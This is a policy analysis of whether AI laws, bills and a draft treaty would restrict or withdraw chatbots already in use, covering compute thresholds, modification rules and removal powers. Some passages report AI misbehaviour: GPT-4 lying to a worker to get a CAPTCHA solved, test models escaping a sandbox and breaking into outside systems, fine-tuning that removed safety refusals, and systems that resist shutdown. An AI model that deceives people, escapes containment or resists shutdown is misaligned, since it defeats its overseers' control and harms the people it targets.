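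The programme is less demanding than one might expect from the fine. A developer must take part and hand over whatever the department requests, which may include the code, training data and weights, but it does not have to pass. The department would report on the risks it found, and the bill gives it no power to ban a system that does badly. xAI could therefore keep Grok 4 on sale by cooperating. Hawley and Blumenthal also defined superintelligence, but only as something for the department to assess, whereas the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit it.

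The ban on deployment has no start date of its own, but the department would have 90 days to set up the programme. A prosecutor reading the law literally could argue that, for up to 90 days, companies were offering every large chatbot illegally because they weren't taking part in the programme. A court would be unlikely to fine a company for failing to join a programme that did not exist, but adding a clause to delay the ban would remove the doubt.

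Mitt Romney and four other senators had used the same definition of "deploy" in an earlier bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. They introduced it two weeks before that Congress ended, and it did not pass. It too had a threshold of 10^26 operations and no exemption for released models. A model had to be "accessible to users in the United States" to count, which fits a chatbot on sale better than one still in the laboratory.

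But the duties in Romney's bill fall on a person "seeking to deploy" a model. That person must test it for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks and send the results to a new office in the Department of Commerce, which may then start a review lasting up to 90 days. xAI already sells access to Grok 4, so in ordinary English it is not "seeking to deploy" the model. If xAI had no duty to report to the office, the office would have no occasion to start a review, and it could not prohibit the model without one.

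The newer House bills distinguish more clearly between old and new models. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It follows California's approach by requiring a developer to publish a report only when it deploys a model "that is new or includes a substantial modification". The developer could publish the report on the day of release, so even a new model would not have to wait for approval. Large developers would have a year to publish a risk framework covering all their frontier models, including old ones, and outside auditors would check it.

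Obernolte turned much of the draft into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). He introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to two committees, according to the bill-tracking service LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill clearly treats deployment as continuing after the first day, since developers must keep their audit reports "for as long as a frontier model of such developer is deployed", plus five years. It also explicitly covers continued service, because starting a year after enactment, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee.

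The statement contains only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, though the requirement to file it resembles a licence in form. The penalty for operating without it is $10,000 a day, a hundredth of the minimum in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. xAI could comply with this clause for Grok 4 by filing the statement once a year.

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which Mark Warner introduced in the U.S. Senate as S. 5061 on 21 July, has no compute threshold. It covers any model that shows, or that someone could modify to show, high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. Warner's office believes that only "a few known models" can yet find and exploit severe software flaws on their own (*A Framework for America's AI Future*, 2026). The bill's definition is wider, and a regulator could apply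 it to a chatbot of any size.

Warner's proposal would mainly require a provider to give the National Security Agency access to a model at least 21 days before the provider "introduces" it into commerce. The law firm King & Spalding, in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*, contrasts this with the voluntary framework that the White House had set up by executive order. The word "introduces" seems to exclude Grok 4, because xAI introduced the model in 2025 and can't give anyone access 21 days before a date that has passed. Users would get new models up to three weeks later than they otherwise might, unless the developer gave the agency access while finishing its own tests.

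### When does an update make a new model?

Several of these texts protect Grok 4 only as long as it remains the same model. Companies retrain their chatbots often, so the rule for modified versions may affect users sooner than the rule for old ones.

The Commission's guidelines count everything the original developer does after the large pretraining run, including post-training after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. DeepSeek's R1 is a later stage of DeepSeek-V3 under this approach. xAI could keep improving Grok 4 and still have the 2027 deadline, because only a new pretraining run would produce a new model.

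Another company that modifies a model becomes its provider, with duties of its own, if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Grok 4, that would be about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, more than was used to train almost any complete model on record. If the company doesn't know the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A business that adapts a chatbot to its own documents would use far less than either amount.

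SB 1047, which had a lower limit, would have counted a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. That many operations is about 6 per cent of the compute originally used to train Grok 4.

California's current law does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report, so a developer such as xAI makes the first judgement and the state's attorney general can dispute it.

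Obernolte and Trahan's draft defines "substantial modification" oddly, as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. Its examples are a new feature, a new way for customers to fine-tune the model, and the release of its weights. If xAI gave Grok 4 control of a user's computer without changing the weights, it might have to file a report. If it retrained Grok 4 to be much better at chemistry and kept it in the same app, the deployment would look unchanged even though the model had become more dangerous. Elsewhere, the draft lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alongside "other substantial modification", which suggests that retraining should count. The FRONTIER Act keeps the definition but gives an official 180 days to write detailed criteria.

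The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the June draft mentions reports only for "any new frontier model" and leaves out modified ones. The draft also uses the term "material modification", but there it means a change to the company's risk framework, not to the chatbot.

Warner's bill and the two older Senate bills have no rule for updates. Under Warner's bill, if each retrained version counts as a model that the provider "introduces", a company would have to give the agency access and wait three weeks before it could correct a fault through retraining. If an update counts as part of the old model, the company could make the correction the same day.

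A model can also cross a threshold while it is on sale, because California and both House texts add later training to the original total. Suppose a company pretrains a chatbot with 9 × 10^25 operations, releases it, and then uses another 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26, which brings the chatbot under the law. The company would have to produce reports and a framework, but it could keep the chatbot available while preparing them.

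Officials could extend these laws to smaller models by lowering the threshold, but only some of them would be free to do so. The European Commission can change its figure through a delegated act, a type of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted it. The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so GPT-4, which used about a fifth of 10^26 operations in training, would not be covered unless Congress passed another law.

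### Who could order a chatbot off the market?

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where this is necessary and appropriate. "Making available" covers continued supply, so the power extends to chatbots people already use. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

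It is debatable whether the Commission could use this power against Grok 4 before August 2027. The transition provision postpones the provider's obligations, so it is hard to argue that the provider is in breach of them before then. But Article 93 also lets the Commission demand safeguards when an evaluation raises serious concern about systemic risk, and the transition provision does not mention the Commission's powers. In a real emergency, the Commission would probably act and let the courts decide whether it had the authority.

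The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed power of this kind. The Section-by-Section Summary from Trahan's staff says the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

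An order under that section could take Grok 4 away from its users overnight, because the secretary may skip the usual warning if the danger is too imminent. But the standard is high. The risk must be present or impending, and the harm must again be 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The section would also limit the government, because no other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds.

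Romney's bill would have let the Department of Commerce prohibit deployment of a model with "insufficiently mitigated" risks, and anyone who knowingly defied the order could have faced up to ten years in prison. Because this power depended on a review before deployment, it was much better suited to blocking a new model than to removing one already released.

Warner's bill would require a provider to withdraw a model, including a chatbot people had begun to use, if it released the model without first giving the agency access. Under the enforcement clause in the U.S. Senate text, the provider would have seven days to show that it has given the agency access and that the model has been "withdrawn from interstate and foreign commerce." Otherwise, it would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model is available. Warner did not specify when a withdrawn model could return.

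### Grok 4 on the first day

The table assumes that Epoch AI's estimate is roughly right, that xAI has not modified the model, and that the company cooperates.

| Text | Status | How the rule treats Grok 4 | What users would notice on the first day |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Covered, with duties due by 2 August 2027 | Nothing, or more refusals if xAI tightens its safeguards |
| California SB 53 | In force | Covered by the company's risk framework; no new report | Nothing |
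| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | As in California, plus registration | Nothing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | Probably much as in California | Probably nothing |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | Banned only if it poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Nothing, unless xAI or a court finds such a risk |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act | Died in January 2025 | Probably outside the review, since xAI has already deployed it | Nothing |
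| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Bill | Covered; xAI must join the testing programme | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act | Draft | Covered by the framework and audits within a year | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Covered; xAI must file a statement to keep operating it | Nothing, unless the secretary issues an emergency order |
| Secure AI Development Act | Bill | Probably outside the 21-day rule | Nothing |

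If xAI refused to cooperate, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the harshest effect, because it would make selling access to Grok 4 illegal. Under California's and New York's laws, the company would owe penalties, but the chatbot would stay up.

Developers of downloadable models can write the documents but can't suspend other people's copies, so SB 1047 limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controls. Both older Senate bills count the release of an open model as deployment, and Romney's also treats anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer. A start-up that adapted a downloaded model trained with more than 10^26 operations could therefore have faced the same testing duties as the company that trained it.

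### Would companies withdraw chatbots of their own accord?

A law can permit a chatbot and still discourage a company from offering it, because the company has to pay auditors, reveal its methods to outsiders and risk a fine for mistakes. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports an industry complaint that the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing rules would endanger trade secrets. That worry is stronger under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which would let the government request a model's weights. A foreign developer might prefer to leave the American market.

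Some evidence suggests that firms react this way, though it concerns new products. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming image-reading Llama models in the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. Its licences for those models later excluded companies based in the EU. The dispute was mainly about privacy law and the use of personal data for training. Meta did not withdraw the models it had already released, and Llama 3.1-405B, which is above the 10^25 threshold, remained available to Europeans.

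Since compute-threshold rules took effect, no major developer appears to have withdrawn a chatbot and named a compute threshold as the reason. The EU's duties for new models began on 2 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 five days later, including in Europe. Meta refused to sign the European Commission's voluntary code of practice for such models but kept offering its assistant there. SB 53 has applied in California since January 2026, and ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are still available in the state. But regulators have barely begun to enforce these rules, so companies have not yet had to weigh a large fine against a product's revenue.

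Compliance costs also look modest compared with what companies spend on their models. Training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours, according to Epoch AI, which comes to about $490 million at the two dollars per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed. A company would have little reason to withdraw a model that expensive to avoid paperwork. The American laws also apply the framework and audit requirements to the company as a whole, so xAI would save little by dropping one model while it kept selling others.

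That reasoning is weaker for an old model. The training money is already spent, so the company compares the cost of compliance with what the model still earns. By August 2027 Grok 4 will be two years old, and xAI will have to document and test it to European standards if it still offers the model there. It may well move the remaining users to a newer model instead. Companies also retire old models for commercial reasons, so if xAI withdraws Grok 4 from Europe that summer, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the law contributed.

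## Could a ban on superintelligence reach chatbots already in use?

Whether a ban would reach existing chatbots depends mostly on how it defines superintelligence. The term usually means AI that exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, which no company claims to sell. But the main American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, covers much more than that. It appears to let companies keep offering the models they have released, but stop them from retraining the larger ones until a new federal department is ready. It would also permanently ban systems with certain dangerous abilities, which some current chatbots may already have.

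### One sentence and two conditions

The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 pause letter, published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and the former White House adviser Steve Bannon. They call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is also "strong public buy-in".

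The demand is a single sentence. It has no compute threshold or enforcement body, and includes no way to measure either condition. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the institute published at the same time, 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, which suggests that public buy-in was not close.

The signatories object to developing superintelligence, which the introduction describes as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". ChatGPT fell far short of that in October 2025, and the signatories' demand does not mention existing products. The introduction also begins by saying that innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity, which suggests that the signatories were not calling for those tools to be removed.

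Several signatories also distinguished AI tools from superintelligence. The actor Stephen Fry wrote that people can get the most out of AI without reaching for superintelligence. Stuart Russell, one of the researchers consulted on the 2023 letter, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another actor, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, wanted specific tools that help cure diseases, but he also complained about AI that imitates humans and hooks people on worthless content. His complaint covered some products already on the market, but the statement he signed would not restrict them.

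The statement's effect on upgrades is much less clear. Several leading companies say they are trying to build superintelligence, so each new flagship model could be seen as a step in its development or as just a somewhat better chatbot. A government enforcing the prohibition would need a criterion it could check before a company started training. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have tried to define one.

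### What the Sanders–Casar pause would freeze

Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. This reading of the bill relies on the sponsors' summaries and press accounts, which paraphrase its clauses, so some questions about its wording remain open.

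The bill combines a temporary pause, which depends on training compute, with a permanent ban. According to The Standard (2026), the House bill covers systems trained with at least 10^25 "integer or floating-point operations", and the head of the new department would adjust the figure every year. Including integer operations prevents developers from avoiding the rule by training with integer instead of floating-point arithmetic.

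The figure matches the European threshold, so by Epoch AI's estimates the pause would cover GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 4, but not DeepSeek-V3.

During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. The deployment rule is the best evidence on what would happen to existing chatbots, because sponsors who wanted companies to stop serving released models too would have had no reason to single out unreleased ones. Casar also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026) concludes that the bill "wouldn't automatically prohibit every existing chatbot". So a company could very probably go on serving and selling a released model during the pause, although none of these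 accounts quotes a clause that guarantees it.

The restriction on changes is far stricter than anything in the 2023 letter. If the same pause had begun on 29 March 2023, when GPT-4 was already on the market, ChatGPT would have stayed available, but OpenAI could not have fine-tuned GPT-4 that June to call outside programs. OpenAI would also have had to delay the version of GPT-4 that reads images, because it had trained that version but not released it. Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2 would have gone ahead, as they would have under the letter.

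Web browsing and Code Interpreter, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT in the same months, are harder to classify because they changed the product around the model and left the weights mostly as they were. If "modified" refers to the weights, OpenAI could have added both. If it refers to the whole system, a new tool, a new safety filter or a rewritten set of instructions might count as a modification. Under that broader reading, a company that discovered a way to trick its chatbot into giving dangerous advice could keep the chatbot online but could not fix it. An exception for safety fixes would avoid this problem, but the press accounts do not mention one.

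The pause would not apply to smaller models, which can still be fairly capable. DeepSeek-V3, for example, is below the threshold but scored slightly above GPT-4 on the MMLU exam. Companies often serve a cheap model to most of their users and keep the largest for subscribers. A company could therefore keep improving its small chatbot while its flagship stayed the same, unless the secretary lowered the threshold at one of the annual adjustments.

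### How long the freeze might last

The pause has no end date. The Standard reports that it would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules.

That could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau took a year to open and did not issue its central rule on mortgage lending until January 2013. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would start with fewer experts and have to compete for them with some of the best-paying companies in the world. "Fully staffed" is also a demanding condition if taken literally, because government departments nearly always have vacancies.

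Politics could also lengthen the wait, because the Senate would have to confirm a secretary. A president who disliked the law would only prolong the pause by leaving the department's posts empty. Meanwhile, the covered chatbots would keep running on weights that nobody could correct or update.

### Would a released model need approval later?

Once the pause ended, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Roll Call reports that firms would have to submit a plan to the department before starting development, then get final approval before public deployment.

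Approval "before deployment" fits a new model much better than one people have already used for a year. Tom's Guide likewise expects the reviews to apply to "qualifying future models". But it also reports that companies would need authorisation to "develop or distribute" qualifying models, and selling a new subscription to an old chatbot could count as distributing it. If so, every covered model would eventually need a permit.

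Even if an old model needed no permit, its next update might need one, because a retrained version is in some sense a new system. Companies would presumably want to retrain soon after a long freeze, so the department could have to review updates to most of the country's large chatbots at once in its first months. Users would keep the old versions while they waited.

According to the sponsors' summary, the department would also monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" for dangerous capabilities. This would include released chatbots, whether or not the company had ever needed approval.

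### Two definitions in three weeks

The permanent ban applies to what a system can do. Its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their description of it between their 3 September summary announcing the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, and their 23 September press release introducing it. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints the press release.

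| | Summary of 3 September | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | Matches or exceeds human performance | Exceeds human performance |
| Breadth | "a broad range of domains or tasks" | "most domains" |
| Modified systems | Includes a system that someone could easily modify to reach that level | No mention |
| Threat to humanity | Able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

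A system has to meet only one of the two tests, either the comparison with humans or the threat to humanity.

Under the first version of the comparison, a chatbot that only matched people on a broad range of tasks would have been a superintelligence. The sponsors did not say which people. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the 2020 paper that introduced the MMLU exam, reported that people without special training got 34.5 per cent of the questions right and estimated that experts in each subject would get about 90 per cent. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, far above the ordinary person and slightly below the experts. One exam would not prove that GPT-4 matched people on a broad range of tasks, but a prosecutor who took the ordinary person as the standard could easily have added evidence from translation, summarising and programming.

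The clause on modification made the ban even broader, because a model could have been legal on the day of its release and become illegal when somebody found an easy way to improve it. Whether post-training like DeepSeek's work on R1 counts as "easy" depends on who is doing it.

The second version is narrower in both level and breadth, but it still does not say which humans the system must exceed. A current flagship model may well outperform the average adult in most domains that consist of reading and writing, but it would be much harder to claim that it outperforms the best specialist in each field. The Future of Life Institute avoided this problem by writing "all humans". Sanders seems to mean something similar, since he told the Associated Press about a system that "becomes smarter than human beings" and could act outside their control. But a court would give more weight to the bill's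 text than to an interview.

The change on modified systems is the least certain of the four, because the press release may have left out a clause that is still in the bill. The release also shortened the second test, which the Associated Press still describes as the ability "to plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment. If the bill drops "undermining" from that test, the change would help existing products, since someone could accuse an ordinary chatbot of undermining the government by writing propaganda, but no ordinary chatbot could overthrow it.

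### The ban on dangerous abilities

A current chatbot is more likely to come under another part of the ban. The 3 September announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, extends the ban to systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". By 23 September the sponsors were using the term "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists three: a system's capacity to give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions.

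A system could have one of these abilities, most clearly the ability to deceive humans, and still be far from superintelligent. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4, during a safety test, had asked a hired worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep robots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight. Any chatbot that can write fiction can write a convincing lie. Sanders and Casar presumably mean something more serious, such as a system that misleads its developers about what it is doing, but a legal definition would have to distinguish that from simply writing a lie.

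Weapons uplift is a narrower category, and developers have rated their own models for it. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In August 2025, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" in biology and chemistry, its rating for models that could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Both companies called these steps precautions and did not claim to have shown that their models could give this much help. A regulator could still cite the ratings when asking why such a model should stay on the market.

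The third item is less of a problem for a plain chatbot, because inference does not change a model's weights. But companies give their models tools for writing and running code, and a model with enough access could edit its own instructions or help train its successor. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that at the press call Casar singled out recursive self-improvement as a particular concern, in which AI systems build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. Many programmers already use chatbots to write AI software, so the bill would have to distinguish an assistant that helps an engineer from a system that replaces one.

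Whether a ban reached existing chatbots would depend largely on whether officials tested the model or the product. Developers usually assess the model with its safeguards removed or weakened, because a thief or a clever user might get around them. The public uses a product that refuses most dangerous requests. A company could keep its chatbot legal by improving its filters if officials took refusals into account. If they considered only the model's underlying ability, the company would have to change the model or withdraw it.

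### Removing an ability, or the whole system

The department would "supervise the removal" of dangerous capabilities, and the sponsors' examples include unauthorised cyberattacks. This could be a mild remedy for a chatbot if the company could retrain the model to lose the dangerous capability and users could keep the rest. But removing one skill from a model is difficult, because the weights do not store skills in separate places. A model that is worse at breaking into computers may also be worse at finding bugs in a customer's own code.

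The remedy also conflicts with the pause, at least as the press describes it. Retraining a model to remove an ability is a modification, and the pause forbids modifying covered systems. A company apparently could not make its chatbot safer in this way until the department had opened and written its rules.

Tom's Guide reports a stronger power as well. The department could order potentially dangerous systems "disconnected from the internet, modified or rendered inoperative". These orders would have quite different effects on a user:

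- Disconnection might mean only that the chatbot could no longer browse the web. But people reach ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini over the internet, so cutting off the servers would end the service.
- Modification would leave users with a weaker or more cautious chatbot under the same name.
- Making the system inoperative would take it away, and for a superintelligence the sponsors go further and want the department to supervise its destruction.

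The commerce secretary's emergency power under the FRONTIER Act has a time limit and applies only to imminent, large-scale harm. The press accounts of the Sanders–Casar bill mention no comparable limits. If the bill has none, its power over existing chatbots is the widest in any of the American bills.

The penalties might lead companies to act before the department did. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others a ten-year ban from the AI industry, according to The Standard. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that dissolves a company, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. A large developer can weigh a fine of a million dollars a day against revenue, but not dissolution,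 which would end every product it offered, including chatbots that had broken no rule. A cautious board might therefore withdraw a doubtful model early to protect the others.

With downloadable models, the legal risk could extend beyond the developer. Tom's Guide reports that the ban covers developing, deploying, acquiring and distributing a prohibited system, and that people unaffiliated with any AI company could go to prison. An ordinary subscriber to a hosted chatbot doesn't acquire the model in the usual sense. Someone who downloaded a banned model's weights and offered them to others would be at much greater legal risk.

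### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is about as hard a case as any on the market. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September 2026, the day Sanders announced the bill. Axios reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Two days before the release began, OpenAI said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest on its scale.

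The pause would almost certainly cover Astra. OpenAI has not published Astra's training compute, but even GPT-4 was probably over the threshold, and frontier training runs have grown much larger since. OpenAI could probably keep serving Astra because it released the model before the bill was introduced, but it could not retrain the model.

Whether the permanent ban would apply depends first on how the AI compares with humans. Roll Call describes AGI as theoretical AI that could equal human reasoning, and superintelligence as AI that surpasses it. Under the 3 September definition, which required only that AI match humans, Brockman would have come close to admitting in his remark that his company was selling a banned product. The 23 September wording seems to leave Astra outside the ban, since matching humans is no longer enough for the ban to apply.

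But OpenAI uses a more demanding definition of AGI. Its 2018 charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That is very similar to the revised definition's system that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". If Brockman meant AGI in OpenAI's sense, the revised definition might still cover Astra. OpenAI could answer that economically valuable work is only part of human thought, and that its president was speculating on launch day. A regulator would certainly quote the remark, though it is weak evidence of what the model can do.

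The cybersecurity rating is firmer evidence. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI reserved "Critical" for models that could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. The sponsors list unauthorised cyberattacks among the capabilities that the department must ensure are removed. OpenAI would reply that the public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests, so its users do not get this ability. The outcome would then depend on whether the model or the product is tested.

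Events in the summer of 2026 would make that defence harder. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI models under test escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, and a Meta model hacked another company. All of this happened in testing, not through an ordinary customer's chat window, but it shows that the ability can lead to real attacks when the surrounding controls fail.

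The reported provisions would probably leave Astra in service at first, but frozen. Astra would be among the first models the department examined once it opened, and the dangerous-ability rules would threaten it more than the definition of superintelligence. An order to remove or restrict its hacking skills seems more likely than a complete shutdown, since the rest of the model is useful and the sponsors provide for removing such skills. This assumes the department would prefer the mildest remedy available, which the reported text does not require.

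### A small older chatbot

The pause would not cover Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, because training its largest version took about a twelfth of the compute threshold. A company could serve it, fine-tune it and release new versions throughout the pause.

The comparison with humans would not bring Llama 2 under the ban either, on any sensible reading. The model's 68.9 per cent on MMLU is twice what people without special training scored, but it makes elementary mistakes in arithmetic and loses track of long tasks. Under the first definition, someone could have cited that score to argue that Llama 2 matched the average person across 57 subjects, but that argument is very weak under the revised wording.

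The old clause on modification would probably have spared Llama 2 as well. In 2023, Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish fine-tuned its chat versions to stop refusing harmful requests, at a cost of less than $200 per model. This modification was easy, but it added little to what the models could do, and nobody could have turned Llama 2 into a system of human ability for $200.

The remaining precursor characteristic is deception. It is unclear from the reports whether the rule on these characteristics has a compute threshold. If it has none, and if "deceive humans" covers writing a plausible lie on request, the rule would ban Llama 2 and nearly every other chatbot ever released. The sponsors probably don't want this, since Casar said the bill would not even pause all AI systems. Still, limiting the rule to covered models would be safer, as would defining deception as something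 a system does against its operators' wishes.

### What critics object to, and how the sponsors reply

The announced definition could be criticized for confusing human-level AI with superintelligence. AI developers treat these as different stages, and a law that bans both as superintelligence could prohibit a useful assistant for being as good as a person. The sponsors partly met this objection by changing "match or exceed" to "exceeds". But the rules on precursor characteristics partly revive it, since a system can deceive people or help with a weapon without reaching human level.

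There is a serious argument for drawing the line early: a ban that applied only once a superintelligence existed might come too late, because the system could by then resist being switched off. If human-level AI could also take over the work of AI researchers, superintelligence might follow quickly. Casar's emphasis on recursive self-improvement fits this reasoning. But an early line is bound to come closer to products people already use, and the bill would be easier to defend if it said what should happen to them.

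Some people who share the sponsors' worries think the bill is the wrong way to address them. Roll Call quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, crediting Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously. But he did not endorse the ban and said "a more measured approach is necessary". Earlier that month he had called on Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable agreement.

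Others object to a mandatory pause in one country alone. Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry had raised this concern. The sponsors' answer is to make it US policy to pursue international agreements, coordinate with allies and use export controls. But the domestic pause would not depend on any of these, so American developers could be stopped while foreign ones continued. The best new chatbots might then be foreign and illegal to offer in the United States.

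The Trump administration rejects the whole approach. The Standard reports that an executive order rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released, and Common Dreams quotes Trump telling the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence". Sanders's office replies that Meta and OpenAI have themselves said they would halt development if a system went beyond their ability to operate it safely, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. Casar said that relying on an industry's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". Sanders answered the charge of alarmism by saying he would rather be an alarmist than a grandfather "asleep at the wheel".

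A few people inside the companies agree with him. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, issued statements supporting the bill. Scholz called a ban on superintelligence development "a positive change for the foreseeable future". Their published remarks are about what companies might build next, and neither man calls for removing a current chatbot.

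### Where the bill stands

In early October 2026 the Senate bill was with the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill with the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. According to the Associated Press, the legislation is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs.

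The bill's sponsors want Democrats to make it a top priority if the party wins back the House and Senate in the elections of 3 November. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, one of the original sponsors, wants a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda "on day 1". Winning both chambers would get the bill a hearing, but Trump could veto it if it passed, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. The sponsors could also rewrite the bill before trying again. They changed their description of superintelligence within three weeks in September, and a 2027 version could restrict existing chatbots more or less than this one.

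## What would an international cap on training leave running?

Many campaigners want a treaty because a national pause would not bind foreign developers. Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the most detailed draft in November 2025. Its fifteen articles, written for a coalition led by the United States and China, would forbid anyone to train another model the size of today's flagships, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues say people would keep their access to "current, safe AI applications".

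That promise mostly holds for the chatbots people use now. None of the articles forbids running a model that already exists, and the commentary gives ChatGPT as an example of a service that could continue. But inspectors would watch the chips behind it and switch off any whose use they could not verify. The promise also depends on an August 2025 judgement that the models of that time were safe enough to run.

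### What companies could still train

Below 10^22 FLOP, anybody could train a model without asking permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and give officials supervised access to its data. The developer could start training only after an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, had approved the run in writing. Above 10^24, training would be illegal.

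The draft agreement caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP, which is lower than its cap on training. It counts any further training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, so the lower cap would apply to further training of existing chatbots.

These figures are low enough that nobody could train DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B, two downloadable models, from scratch again. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 5 × 10^24. Anyone who has the weights could still run the models and train them further with up to 10^23 FLOP, about a fortieth of R1's total and a fiftieth of gpt-oss-120B's.

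| Past training | FLOP | Under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training of DeepSeek-V3 | about 6 × 10^21 | Allowed without approval |
| Extending DeepSeek-V3 to longer texts | about 1.5 × 10^23 | Prohibited if done to an existing model |
| Llama 2, largest version | 8.4 × 10^23 | Allowed if both inspectors approve |
| DeepSeek-R1, with its base model | about 4 × 10^24 | Prohibited |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10^24 | Prohibited |

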